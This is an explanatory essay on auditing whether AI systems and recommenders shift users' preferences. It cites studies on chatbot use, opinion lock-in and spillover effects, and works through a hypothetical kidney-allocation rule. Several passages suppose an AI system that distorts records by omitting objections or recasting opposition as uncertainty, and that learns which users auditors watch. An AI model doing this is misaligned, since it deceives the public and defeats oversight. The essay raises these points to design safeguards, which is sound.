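The recommender that best satisfied users' current preferences was the worst at satisfying the preferences they would otherwise have had. These figures use the simulated users' true behaviour, which nobody would know in practice. When the researchers used the trained network's estimates instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But those estimates imply a D of only 3.53 for the unpenalised recommender, less than half the true figure. An auditor using the network could have identified the worse system but greatly underestimated its influence.

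The researchers also designed the simulation to reward shifting preferences, and they caution that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. The method works best with records from many different recommenders. If everyone had used the same kidney system for ten years, the records would not show how people respond to another one. A random baseline would not be neutral if the app picked from arguments the system had written.

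### Studies that last for weeks

Recent studies have followed real people for longer than a single conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from other people, but only when the conversations were personal. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the study could compare topics but not show how preferences would have changed without a chatbot.

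*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) came closer to having an unexposed comparison group. It compared 2,028 people assigned to talk with an AI every weekday for four weeks to 1,506 assigned only one conversation in the month. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people for five days and found that several changes in how they interacted with AI came mainly from repeated use, not from personalisation. A health service that compared tailored and untailored versions of its app could therefore miss much of the app's effect, because both groups would be using it repeatedly.

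An auditor could also look for narrowing in a whole population's opinions. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model an AI that learns people's beliefs and passes the combined result back to them. People treat this as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose there are N − 1 people and one AI, the AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂. If

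(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group never settles on the right answer, but grows more confident anyway. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. The model concerns questions with a right answer, so it fits beliefs about survival figures better than the weighing of years against waiting.

The researchers then examined 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages narrowed over time among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. It also tended to narrow faster after model updates, though the result varied with the measure and the model. They call this evidence preliminary and ask for randomised trials. Opinions about the kidney rule might also narrow because people had found a better answer, so narrowing alone would not show that a verdict had been manufactured.

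### How the comparison can fail

People without the app would still talk to people who have it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a Facebook feature let users tell friends that they had voted. The feature produced 60,000 extra votes among the users who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. A simple comparison of individuals would have missed most of the effect.

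Suppose 30% of the public would have approved of the kidney rule if the app had never existed, but relatives and news reports raised approval in the unexposed group to 41%. The measured gap would still be 21 points, but the app's full effect on its users would be 32 points. Huszár and colleagues similarly expect that their comparison underestimated the effect of Twitter's ranking, because the control group saw posts shared by everyone else.

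The health service could reduce this problem by giving or withholding the app across whole regions, but it would then have far fewer units to compare. If approval would vary between regions with a standard deviation of 8 points even without the app, comparing five regions with the app to five without would give a margin of error of about 12 points, twice as large as before.

Once everybody uses an app, taking it away from some people does not recreate an unexposed group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to testing a language-learning app by asking long-time users to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that would not show the app had taught them nothing. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports a seven-week experiment on X in which switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political opinions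 in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect. Users had started following conservative activists while the feed was on and kept following them after it was switched off.

People who choose to avoid AI are not a good substitute either. In three experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who chose to share an emotional experience with an AI thought other people were much more judgmental than AI, while those who chose a person saw no difference. A panel of people who had refused the kidney app might likewise trust doctors more or be more attached to queues. If they rejected the rule, they might have done so for those reasons rather than because they hadn't used the app.

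The health service could instead compare the panel's views with records of what people thought in year one. But if the kidney system keeps those records, it could leave out the strongest objections or summarise firm opposition as uncertainty. The comparison would then show little change in opinion.

### Evidence to set aside at the start

The health service could protect some evidence by writing down its criteria before it adopts the rule. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), for example, named ten outcomes in advance for a six-month experiment with social media feeds. The health service might require the rule to deliver at least 900 years of life for each percentage point it takes from older patients' share. If the rule delivered 757 and the panel approved it anyway, the health service would know the panel was using a different standard and could ask why.

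The criteria would miss harms that nobody foresaw and, like any fixed standard, could contain today's moral mistakes. The health service should use the criteria to question the verdict but not to train the system, so that the system gains nothing by stopping people from changing their minds.

It could also record several hundred people explaining what they think of the rule and why, then store dated copies that nobody can edit. A later panel could hear the case for waiting one's turn from people who had never used the app. The recordings would be expensive to make well, and the speakers could rely only on forecasts and not answer new arguments.

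An outside body could keep the criteria, the recordings and the list of people without the app. This would prevent what happened at Twitter, which used differences between its two groups to improve its ranking and so changed the ranking that the experiment was measuring. It would also stop the kidney system from learning which users the auditors were watching. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outsiders could run their own trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, although the experiment in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* could not change what people saw in mobile apps.

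Outside custody would also give another organisation access to patients' private conversations, and it could delay repairs if the developers were not allowed to see what had gone wrong. The custodian would need a way to examine millions of conversations. If it used an AI system to summarise them, its staff would have to read a random sample to check that the summaries did not also leave out the older patients.
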